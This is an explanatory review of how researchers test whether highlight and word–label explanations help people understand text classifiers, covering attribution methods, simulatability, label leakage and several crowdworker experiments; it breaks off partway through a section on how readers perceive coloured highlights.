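# Human evaluation of explanations for text classifiers

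## Two kinds of explanation and how people are tested on them

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or "positive" or "negative" to a product review. Most text classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled rather than following hand-written rules, so researchers have developed methods for explaining a prediction after the classifier has made it. A highlight explanation marks the words that most influenced the label. A word–label explanation explains why a word goes with a label, for instance by showing how writers typically use it. To test whether either kind helps people understand a classifier, researchers show participants texts, predictions and explanations, and then give them a task.

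### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Logistic regression is one of the simplest text classifiers. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes it as a weighted sum of evidence. The classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, often one for each word in its vocabulary. It multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. A word with a positive weight is evidence for the label, and a word with a negative weight is evidence against it. The total is the score, z, which can take any value. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and the classifier assigns the label if that probability is above 0.5.

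The number for each word is often its TF-IDF value, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, compute the term frequency as a normalised count of the word in the text. The inverse document frequency is the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. A word such as "the", which occurs in practically every document, therefore gets a value near log 1 = 0, while a rarer word counts for more. The exact formula varies between software packages. For example, according to its documentation, *TfidfTransformer* in the standard programming library scikit-learn adds 1 to the inverse document frequency so that words found in every document keep some influence.

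An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose a training set holds 10,000 reviews, half of them positive, and 1,000 of the reviews contain the word "problems". The inverse document frequency of "problems" is then the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. A new review reads, "Nothing but problems with this charger, so I returned it." "Problems" is one of its ten words, so the word's term frequency is 0.1 and its TF-IDF value is 0.23. If the classifier has learned a weight of 3.9 for "problems", the word contributes +0.9 to the score for "positive". Suppose also that "returned" contributes −0.4, the other words contribute nothing, and the bias is 0.2. The score is 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.7, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.67, so the classifier labels this complaint "positive".

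A highlight explanation of the prediction would mark "problems" as the main evidence for "positive" and "returned" as evidence against it. This is correct as an account of the arithmetic. Removing "problems" and leaving everything else unchanged would lower the score to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, which would flip the label.

The example also shows the difference between global and local explanations. The weight of 3.9 applies to every text the classifier reads, so a list of the largest weights is a global explanation, which covers the classifier's behaviour over all inputs. The contribution of +0.9 applies only to this review, so it is part of a local explanation. The two kinds of explanation can rank words differently. Horn and colleagues point out that a classifier may give a very large weight to a word that occurs in only a few documents and so plays no part in most predictions.

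### Finding the important words in complex models

A neural network has no single weight per word to read off, so researchers have devised other ways of dividing its output among the words of a text. Four of them recur in experiments with people:

- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes words at random from many copies of the text, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most.
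- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, credits each word with the average change in the output when that word joins the others, taken over every order in which the words could be added.
- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in small steps from a neutral input to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way.
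- Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, applied to text, passes the output score backwards through the network, splitting it at each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed, until the words hold the whole score.

These methods can disagree even when we know exactly how the model works. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value is the weight times the difference between a word's value and its average value. If "problems" averages 0.02 across all reviews, its share in the charger review is about 0.8, compared with 0.9 from the plain product. Sundararajan and colleagues show a larger disagreement with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input,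 while averaging over orders, as SHAP does, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. Which words are most important therefore depends partly on how importance is defined, and participants in an experiment on highlights are always reacting to one such definition.

### What a highlight leaves out

Someone who sees "problems" marked as evidence for "positive" may well suspect a fault in the classifier. In the invented training data, though, the association is real. Of the 1,000 reviews that contain "problems", 640 are positive, against half of all reviews. The reason appears only when the 1,000 are split by the words around "problems":

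| Reviews containing "problems" | Number | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the phrase "no problems" | 520 | 500 | 96% |
| All others | 480 | 140 | 29% |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 64% |

Satisfied customers write that they had no problems. A classifier that looks at single words cannot tell their reviews from others that mention problems, so it learns a positive weight for the word in every review. The highlight shows this association, while the breakdown explains both the association and the mistake on the charger review, which is one of the 480 and gets the same +0.9 as if it had praised the product.

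Changing the classifier could close part of this gap. A classifier that also counted pairs of words could learn a separate weight for "no problems". Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) tested explanations of the word "problems" on real reviews in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*. They object that word pairs settle only simple cases such as negation, and that much of a word's association with a label depends on wider patterns of use. The attribution methods do not supply those patterns either. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their work leaves open how input features interact and what logic the network follows.

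An unintuitive feature is a word that reliably predicts a label although people would not expect it to. Some unintuitive features reflect a real habit of writers, as "problems" does here, and others come from an accident in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. One of its important words was "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. The word has nothing to do with religion, and a classifier that depends on it would fail on text from elsewhere. A highlighted "Posting" looks as odd as a highlighted "problems", so readers need to know where each association came from to tell the accident from the habit.

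Word–label explanations try to supply that knowledge in several forms. Label counts, such as "of 1,000 reviews with 'problems', 640 were positive", show that the association exists and how strong it is, but not what causes it. Training examples are whole texts that contain the word, sorted by label. The reader has to find the cause in them and may generalise from an untypical review. A contextual pattern is a short phrase from the training data that contains the word and shows how writers use it under a given label, such as "no problems" under "positive" and "problems with" under "negative". Showing a few phrases saves the reader work, but makes the explanation depend more on the person or program that chooses them. The most general form describes a language phenomenon, a habit of writers that would account for several predictive words at once. For example, satisfied reviewers often mention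 the trouble they did not have. Such a description is quick to read, but unlike a count or a quotation, it makes a claim about writers that goes beyond the data shown, and that claim can be false.

Even a true word–label explanation can be misapplied, because it describes a word across many texts, while a prediction concerns one text. A reader who knows only that happy customers often write "problems" may accept the label on the charger review, while one who has seen the table above can notice that the review lacks the word "no" and reject the label.

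### What the experiments measure

Researchers have put quite different questions to participants under the heading of understanding. With the charger review as the text, the main ones look like this:

| Measure | What the participant does | What settles the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier | Guesses the label that the classifier gave | The classifier's output: "positive" |
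| Performing the task | Decides what the review really is | The true label: "negative" |
| Catching errors | Accepts or rejects the classifier's label | Output and true label together: reject |
| Stating reasons | Writes down why "problems" counts towards "positive" | Judges who grade the answers |
| Rating the explanation | Scores it for clarity, helpfulness or trust | Nothing outside the participant |

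The first test measures simulatability, which is how well a person, or a stand-in model, can predict a classifier's outputs with the help of explanations. Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations*, class it as a simplified evaluation, in contrast to tests of whether people achieve what they wanted the explanation for. They note that language researchers mostly run simplified evaluations, and that an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that such tasks predict success in real use poorly. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) also distinguishes understanding an explanation from understanding the model's behaviour. A participant can understand from a highlight that the red word mattered most and still have no idea what the classifier will do with the next review.

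The charger review shows how the same person can do well on one measure and badly on another. Most readers who saw only the highlight on "problems" would presumably guess that the classifier predicted "negative". It actually predicted "positive", although the review is negative. Given the label count, 640 of 1,000, readers would more likely guess the classifier's prediction correctly, but few could say why it was "positive", and some might now misjudge the review. Readers can also guess correctly just because an explanation gives away the label, a flaw that researchers call label leakage.

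Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, found this kind of disagreement in real data. They applied nine methods of choosing words or phrases, two of them random, to neural classifiers of product reviews and scientific abstracts, and gave participants three tasks. In the first, participants saw highlights from a good classifier and a poor one for the same text and picked the more reasonable classifier. In the second, they saw only the top three words or phrases and guessed the document's label, scoring if their guess matched the classifier's prediction. The third used predictions that the classifier had made with low confidence. Participants saw the predicted label, its probability and the fragments for and against it, but not the text, and were asked for the true label. Scores ran from −1 for a confident wrong answer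 to 1 for a confident right one.

On the reviews, LIME scored 0.69 at conveying the predicted label, compared with 0.06 for random words. It did no better than random words on the other two tasks, scoring −0.02 against 0.02 at exposing the poor classifier and 0.02 against 0.05 on the uncertain predictions. An experimenter who had run only the first task would have judged LIME a clear success.

The near-zero result on uncertain predictions combines positive scores when the classifier was right with negative scores when it was wrong. Participants who saw LIME's words scored 0.50 when it was right and −0.45 when it was wrong. With random words, the scores were 0.53 and −0.43. On balance, people went along with the label on the screen, whichever words they saw with it. Following a classifier when it is wrong is overreliance. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and overruling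 it when it is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists a closely related concept, trust calibration, among the three things that user studies typically measure. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists only two studies that measured reliance of any kind, compared with more than twenty that measured performance.

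Performance alone is a weak substitute. Suppose a classifier with two labels is right on 80 of 100 texts. A person who accepts every label gets 80 right. Another person, who accepts 90% of the correct labels and overrules half of the wrong ones, gets 82 right (72 + 10). Their accuracy is nearly the same, though only the second person is exercising any judgement. Some experimenters instead pick 50 texts that the classifier got right and 50 that it got wrong. On that sample, the same two people would score 50 and 70. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the classifier was wrong in the sample, and studies need to report results separately for its right and wrong predictions.

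### Ratings, plausibility and faithfulness

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect but the hardest to interpret. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an experiment outside text classification, compared explanations that people could act on with placebic ones, which look like explanations but have no useful content, and with no explanation. The actionable explanations significantly raised participants' scores on the task, but the groups did not differ significantly on the survey at the end, so a study that relied on the survey would have missed the effect. Ratings can also suggest a larger benefit than people's performance shows. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which people's sense that a system was explainable correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy.

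One reason is that a rating mostly measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the classifier computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that confusing the two is dangerous, since either can occur without the other. In the charger review, highlighting "problems" as evidence for "positive" is faithful but hardly plausible. If the customer had also mentioned a nice box, and the classifier had given "nice" a weight of zero, highlighting "nice" would have convinced many readers but been unfaithful. The risk is greater with written explanations. The paper gives the example of a separate program that learns from human-written explanations to produce similar ones. Its output may read well, but there is no guarantee that it describes the classifier at all.

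*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats plausibility as persuasiveness, which an explanation can have whether or not the prediction is correct. Optimising explanations for high ratings then means optimising them to persuade, which the paper calls an ethical issue. There is some case for this, because an explanation that nobody understands is useless however faithful it is. But participants who see only a text and its highlights cannot see how the classifier reached its prediction, so their approval is not evidence of faithfulness. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the classifier itself, such as removing "problems" and checking whether the score falls.

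### Groups, controls and comparisons

Experiments compare conditions, and researchers assign participants to them in one of two standard ways. In a between-subjects design, each participant works under one condition, and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant works under several conditions, and the researchers compare that person's results across them. The within-subjects design needs fewer people and removes differences in skill between groups, but participants carry what they learn in one condition into the next. For example, a participant who learns from a list of contextual patterns that reviewers write "no problems" will still know this when the highlight-only condition begins. Varying the order of conditions spreads such effects evenly but doesn't remove them. Qu and colleagues chose a between-subjects design partly to prevent this problem.

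How to interpret a difference between conditions depends on the control condition, which lacks the feature being tested. If the control group sees only the text and the other group also sees a predicted label and highlights, any gain could come from the label alone. Showing the control group the label without highlights isolates the effect of the highlights. Random highlights, as in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's experiment, look like an explanation but don't show which words mattered. Placebic explanations similarly look like written reasons but don't explain the prediction.

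A demanding control shows the classifier's prediction and its confidence. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a result in which explanations did not significantly improve performance over simply displaying the AI's confidence scores, although people and AI together outperformed the AI alone.

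## Predicting and changing a classifier's output from its important words

People who understand a classifier should be able to predict how it will label a text, and perhaps to reword the text so that the label changes. Four experiments published between 2018 and 2021 tested whether seeing the important words improves these abilities. The classifiers were typical of their time but small by today's standards, ranging from logistic regression to BERT, a neural network that learns from a large body of general text before it learns to assign labels.

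### Guessing the output from highlighted words

The most direct test is to highlight the important words in a text and ask people what label the classifier gave it. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, did this with two small neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, with 83% test accuracy. The other classified newsgroup messages as "Christianity" or "Atheism", with 94% test accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues had found the misleading word "Posting" on this second task.

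Nguyen compared several ways of choosing the words. LIME ran with either 500 or 5,000 altered copies of each text. Word omission deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. Saliency measures how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. Random words served as the control. Nguyen highlighted either 10 or 20 words in each text.

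More than 400 crowdworkers worked on each set of texts, and five of them judged each highlighted text. They learned from a quiz that they had to guess the classifier's output even when it was wrong. Nguyen deliberately included many texts that the classifier had mislabelled, including 62 of the 162 film reviews. A worker who ignored the highlights and judged every review correctly would therefore have scored only 62%.

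| Words highlighted | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroup messages |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 80% | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85% | 76% |
| Word omission | 87% | 74% |
| Saliency | 85% | 79% |

Highlighted words helped workers guess the classifier's output even when it contradicted the sentiment of the review. When the classifier had called a positive review negative, workers guessed its output correctly 36% of the time with ten random words highlighted and 78% of the time with the ten words chosen by omission. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten saliency words with random ones, workers' accuracy on correctly labelled positive reviews fell from 94% to 74%.

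Workers did badly when the important words were unintuitive features. In one negative film review that the classifier had called positive, the highlighted words included "unhappy", "quentin" and "clint". The classifier had learned from its training reviews to count the two names as positive, but most workers guessed "negative". The classifier also labelled a message from the atheism newsgroup as Christianity, with "thanks", "question" and "seminary" highlighted. All the highlighted words are more common in messages about Christianity, but workers could see from the text that the message came from the atheism group and guessed "Atheism". Nguyen suggests adding the distribution of each word across the labels, or the training documents that most influenced the prediction, both of which would be word–label explanations.

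### How well word-deletion scores predict people's accuracy

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often score highlights automatically by deleting the highlighted words and watching the output. Nguyen used two such scores to see whether they agree with people. The switching point is the share of a text's words that one has to delete, most important first, before the label changes. A low value means that the method found the words that mattered. The other score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), uses probabilities instead of labels. If f(x) is the probability of the predicted label for text x, then for each text

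AOPC = 1/(K + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without its k most important words)],

where k runs from 1 to K. Nguyen set K to 10 and averaged the result over all texts. A high value means that the probability drops fast.

The scores and the crowd's accuracy ranked the methods in roughly the same way. On film reviews, the label changed after deleting 68% of the words in random order, 20% in the order given by LIME with 500 copies, and between 6% and 7% in the order given by each of the other methods. The crowd's accuracy rose in almost the same order.

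For individual texts the agreement was much weaker. On film reviews, the rank correlation between AOPC and the share of workers who guessed correctly was about 0.15 where the classifier was right and 0.29 to 0.37 where it was wrong. On one group of correctly labelled newsgroup messages it was −0.16, so better scores went with worse guesses. Nguyen also fitted a regression to the film-review results, but the switching point, the classifier's confidence and the type of prediction together explained only 18% of the variation in the crowd's accuracy. A deletion score can therefore identify a poor method, but it is a weak guide to whether people will read a particular highlight correctly. For example, a "positive" label may well depend on the word "Quentin", which readers will not take as praise.

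### Which methods suit which purpose

Guessing the output is only one use of an explanation. LIME did unevenly across Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's three tasks, and other methods had their own strengths. Each task used 100 product reviews and 100 scientific abstracts, half of them misclassified. 367 crowdworkers evaluated the reviews, and 121 graduates and postgraduate students in science and engineering evaluated the abstracts.

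Besides LIME, the methods included layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which here selected either single words or phrases. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also devised two methods. Grad-CAM-Text picks the phrases whose detectors inside the network had the strongest effect on the output. The decision-tree method trains a set of yes/no rules to imitate the network and shows the phrases those rules checked. The table gives average scores on a scale from −1 to 1, first for the reviews and then for the abstracts.

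| Method | Spotting the poorer classifier | Recognising the predicted label | Settling uncertain predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
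| Decision trees | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |

The explanations rarely helped people identify the poorer of two classifiers. For the reviews, the poorer network had made only one pass through its training data, and no method did significantly better than random words. Workers who judged the same pair of highlights barely agreed with one another. For the abstracts, the poorer network had been trained on narrow topics, such as quantum physics instead of all physics. LRP phrases helped somewhat when both networks had labelled the abstract correctly, scoring 0.24 against −0.16 for random phrases, but did not help when both were wrong. When the highlights were otherwise about equally sensible, participants also tended to prefer the classifier with more highlighted text.

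LIME's words conveyed the predicted label nearly as well when it was wrong as when it was right. LRP phrases conveyed the label less well, yet they worked better than LIME's words on uncertain predictions about abstracts. One case that suggests why involved a computer science abstract that the network had labelled "physics" with a probability of 0.48, giving "computer science" only 0.07. The phrases LRP identified as evidence for physics included "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients". The participant recognised these as computer science and confidently overruled the network. LIME, by contrast, tends to find persuasive words both for and against a label, which can leave people undecided. So when a label is wrong, an explanation that supports it weakly may be more useful than one that supports it strongly.

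LIME was less successful at conveying the label in a later experiment with BERT. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, recruited 800 crowdworkers and showed them only the 5 to 40 most important words of a film review or news item, with dots replacing the rest. The workers had to choose the text's true label. In the main experiment BERT had labelled every text correctly, so this was also the predicted label. Integrated gradients scored 82 out of 100 on both sets of texts. LIME scored 39 on film reviews and 63 on news, slightly below random words, which scored 43 and 64. Yet LIME had come first on two automatic deletion measures that other researchers had computed for BERT on the same collection of film reviews.

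Part of the reversal may come from how the researchers ran LIME. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 5,000 altered copies of each text, while Lu and colleagues kept a software library's default settings. Nguyen had found that LIME selects markedly better words with more copies. The networks and texts also differed. A result for LIME applies to the particular settings and classifier tested.

Showing more words did not reliably help either. With LIME's words, workers recognised the label of 54 out of 100 film reviews from a shorter list but missed it with a longer one. With integrated gradients, this happened for 28 reviews. Workers correctly labelled one negative review from the first ten words on the list, which included "problem" and "ruins", but got it wrong when they saw 20 words, probably because some of the added words suggested praise.

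### Label leakage

All these guessing tasks are open to label leakage, because people saw an explanation of the prediction they had to guess. Anyone who sees "funniest" and "hilarious" marked can answer "positive" without learning anything that would help with the next review.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes an extreme case, an explainer that produces a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one. A person who worked out the code could predict every output correctly without learning anything about how the classifier uses words. Ordinary explanations can also reveal the output. LIME explanations, for example, are often shown with the predicted probability.

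Leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, since a good reason for calling a review positive will usually suggest that the review is positive. But a correct guess then doesn't show whether the guesser used the reason or only the label it gave away. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a statistical correction. It sorts the texts into two groups by whether the guesser can name the predicted label from the explanation alone. Within each group, it measures how much the explanation improves guesses compared with the text alone. The score is the unweighted average of the two gains. Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The overall gain is 26 points, but the adjusted score is only 10. *Evaluating Explanations* objects that it is unclear how averaging solves the problem, particularly when the leaking explanations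 are trivial. In the invented example, the positive score still comes entirely from the leaking group.

The problem persists in recent studies. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked people to infer a classifier's outputs from explanations of those same outputs. With the paper's own method, accuracy rose from 81% to 98% on beer reviews and from 71% to 87% on news. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence of better understanding, but an unknown part of the gain may be leakage, because participants could see how much each highlighted concept contributed to the label. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) ran a test with anonymised labels and language models as the guessers, and found that merely naming the predicted class beat every explanation method it tried.

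### Forward and counterfactual simulation

A safer remedy is to explain some texts and test people on others. Hase and Bansal (2020) built two tests this way in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their text classifier was a neural network that labelled single sentences from film reviews positive or negative, with 81% accuracy. A second classifier predicted people's income from a table of personal details. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some returned for a second session, for a total of 39 sessions.

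The forward simulation test has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 texts with their true labels and the classifier's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predict the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new texts, without looking back at the examples.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new texts again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations. The new texts are shown without explanations, so no explanation can leak their labels. To do better, participants have to learn something from the 16 examples that applies to new texts.

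In the counterfactual simulation test, participants see a text, its true label, the classifier's output, and an altered version of the text in which a program has swapped some words. They predict the classifier's output for the altered version, then predict it again with an explanation of the original output. The explanation may well reveal the original output, but participants already know it, and copying it would score only 50% because the altered version keeps the original output half the time.

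Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of right and wrong predictions for each label, so that participants could not succeed by working out the true sentiment of a text. They also required an answer to every question, because an explanation that covers only a few kinds of text could otherwise look good if people skipped the rest.

The pair tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation. An anchor is a rule that the output will probably stay the same as long as certain words are present. A prototype explanation shows the stored training example that the classifier treats as most similar to the text. A decision-boundary explanation changes the text word by word until the output flips. The composite explanation combines the other four. Before seeing any explanation, participants predicted the text classifier's output correctly 63% of the time.

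| Explanation | Change in accuracy on text, in points | 95% margin of error | Average rating on text, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | ±9.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | ±9.4 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | ±9.7 | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | ±13.3 | 3.85 |
| Composite | +3.8 | ±11.1 | 4.47 |

None of the changes on text was statistically significant. LIME produced a significant gain of 11 points on the income data, where each input has a few named fields instead of free text. Prototypes produced a significant gain of 9.5 points on the counterfactual test when Hase and Bansal pooled text and income data (p = 0.032). The prototype result is fragile because it is one of ten comparisons in the same analysis, and ten independent comparisons of useless explanations would yield at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time.

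The wide margins also mean that the experiment cannot show that highlights are useless. LIME's true effect on text could have been anywhere from a 9-point loss to an 11-point gain. The forward test also required participants to remember what they had learned from the examples, and some reported that they struggled to do so.

Hase and Bansal's design does not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of repetition. They attribute any improvement to the explanations because nothing else is added in the second round, but participants also study the same examples and answer the same questions in both rounds. Practice alone might raise their scores, and tiredness might lower them. A group that repeated the procedure without explanations would show how much of a change came from repetition.

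Two of the counterfactual questions show how the explanations could help or fail. In one, the classifier had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and the altered version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which stayed in the altered version, and a negative weight to "sucks", which was replaced by a similar word. These weights suggested that the output would stay positive, and it did. Among participants who saw LIME or prototype explanations, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

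The other sentence was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The classifier classified it as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". LIME listed all three of the original words but gave each a weight below 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91 in favour of "positive", so someone who trusted those weights would expect no change. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", but a rule about texts that contain a word doesn't show what the classifier will output when that word is replaced. After seeing the explanations, participants gave only 7 correct answers out of 13, and no method improved on the first round.

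### Ratings compared with accuracy

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed why the system had given its output. On text, LIME received the highest average rating but produced one of the smallest gains. The decision-boundary explanations received the lowest rating and did worst, so lower ratings did not consistently go with larger gains. When the pair analyzed individual answers in the counterfactual test on text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This range is consistent with a modest link, but it gives no reason to use ratings instead of testing people.

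A later experiment found a sharper conflict. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) adapted the forward test to classifiers that decide whether a person or a program such as ChatGPT wrote a text. The 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, each saw one type of explanation and rated three statements about it from 1 to 5. The table gives the average rating for the statement that the explanation helped them understand why the detector made its decision.

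| Explanation | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74% | 64% | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 76% | 78% | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 69% | 70% | 2.57 |

Only LIME's fall was statistically significant, and participants also rated LIME the most useful method on all three statements. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that length may have contributed. A short list may look clearer without being more informative, and LIME listed only the ten most influential words, while SHAP scored every word in the text.

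LIME's words were also less faithful than SHAP's in one of the automatic tests. The researchers spliced together sentences by people and by ChatGPT, then checked whether the highest-scoring word came from the source that the detector had named. LIME did no better than random scores, while SHAP did clearly better. Participants who learned from LIME's lists may therefore have picked up false cues. As in the original experiment, the same people answered the same questions twice, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect of growing familiarity is hard to separate from that of the explanations. But repetition would have affected all three groups, so it cannot easily explain why only one got worse.

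More recent studies apply the method to different systems. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that people predicted a language model's answers to yes/no questions better after reading the model's own written explanations, which is a different task from learning from highlights. Other studies, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), have a language model make the predictions instead of people.

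### Editing a text to change the output

Predicting an output may be too demanding a test of what people have learned, because someone may know that a certain word counts towards "fake" and still be unable to weigh it against a hundred others. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, therefore added a task for which knowing a few such associations would be enough. Participants edited hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its label.

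The classifiers labelled reviews as genuine or fake. People get this right only about 60% of the time, so participants would have few firm expectations about which words matter. A logistic regression classifier was right on 88% of reviews and BERT on 90%.

For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's label. They then saw the label, the classifier's confidence and, in most groups, an explanation. They had three minutes to edit the review, while the label, the confidence and any highlights updated as they typed. They could paraphrase, for example by changing "My husband and I" to "We", but could not alter the experience the review described. A test review followed every two training reviews and worked the same way, except that nobody saw an explanation. Alternating the two kinds of review reduced the memory burden that had troubled Hase and Bansal's participants. Each participant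 worked on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, making seven or eight edits to each.

The 173 crowdworkers were in seven groups that saw different things during training. For the logistic regression classifier, one group saw no explanation and another saw highlights based on the classifier's actual word weights, which are global. For BERT, one group saw no explanation, and two saw local highlights, one from LIME and the other from integrated gradients.

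BERT has no word weights to show, so Arora and colleagues collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews and trained a linear model to reproduce BERT's labels for them. The linear model agreed with BERT on 88% of the reviews. One group saw highlights based on the linear model's word weights. The last group saw the same highlights and a list of the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake".

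| Classifier and explanation during training | Correct guesses of the label, all reviews | Test reviews whose label people changed | Average fall in confidence on test reviews, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53% | 15% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, its own word weights | 55% | 16% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57% | 12% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56% | 8% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 57% | 14% | 10.4 |
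| BERT, imitator's word weights | 61% | 21% | 14.9 |
| BERT, imitator's word weights and word list | 56% | 32% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses of the label. This negative result is stronger than Hase and Bansal's in one respect, because participants could test their ideas on the classifier and see the outcome immediately. It also covers logistic regression, which researchers often consider easy to understand. People who had seen its exact weights on 20 reviews still predicted its labels only slightly better than chance.

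The explanations did differ in the editing task, but local highlights gave no lasting advantage. Integrated gradients helped people change BERT's label while the highlights were on the screen, raising their success rate on training reviews from 15% to 24%, but the benefit disappeared on the test reviews. LIME helped in neither phase, although its group paid attention to the highlights. When people in that group began by replacing a word, they chose one from the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review 67% of the time, but replacing those words did little to change BERT's output.

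The group with the word list changed the label of 32% of the test reviews, compared with 12% in the group without explanations. After adjusting for differences between the sets of test reviews, Arora and colleagues estimated the advantage at 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 11 to 27. The evidence for highlights based on global weights alone is weaker. With the imitator's weights, BERT's confidence fell by 5 points more than in the control group, but the interval runs from just below zero to almost 11. For logistic regression, the extra fall was about 3 points. The paper's text reports this result as significant at the 5% level, but its table of estimates marks it as significant only at the 10% level, with an interval that includes zero.

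A simple imitation of BERT was more useful than methods that examine BERT itself, and one likely reason is consistency. A global weight marks a word the same way every time it appears, so people can learn it from repeated examples. A local score depends on the review, so what people learn from one review may not hold in the next. The list also gives people words to add, because it includes words that count towards "genuine" and that the review may lack, while highlights can show only which words already in the review count towards "fake". Participants used the list this way even when it was no longer on the screen, and 18% of their insertions in test reviews contained a word from it.

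The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. No group saw the list without highlights, and no group saw a list compiled from LIME or integrated-gradients scores over many reviews. Such a list might have worked just as well. People can also succeed at editing with very little understanding of the classifier. The group with the list changed BERT's labels most often but was no better than the control group at guessing them. Its members had learned some words that push BERT toward one label or the other, but the list did not explain why those words should distinguish a genuine review from a fake one.

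## How readers perceive the strength of highlighted words

Highlights usually show a word's importance through colour, with deeper colour for words that influenced the label more. Readers can learn from a highlight only if they take in the importance it displays, and the experiments described so far rested largely on the assumption that they do. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* by asking people how important a coloured word had been to a classifier.

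### Separating displayed from perceived importance

The first experiment used 150 short English sentences from online reviews. Fifty crowdworkers, told that an AI system had classified each sentence's sentiment, read all the sentences in random order. The background of each word ranged from white for no importance to full red for the highest. For one word in each sentence, workers rated how important they thought it was to the model on a scale from 1 to 7, producing 7,500 ratings in total.

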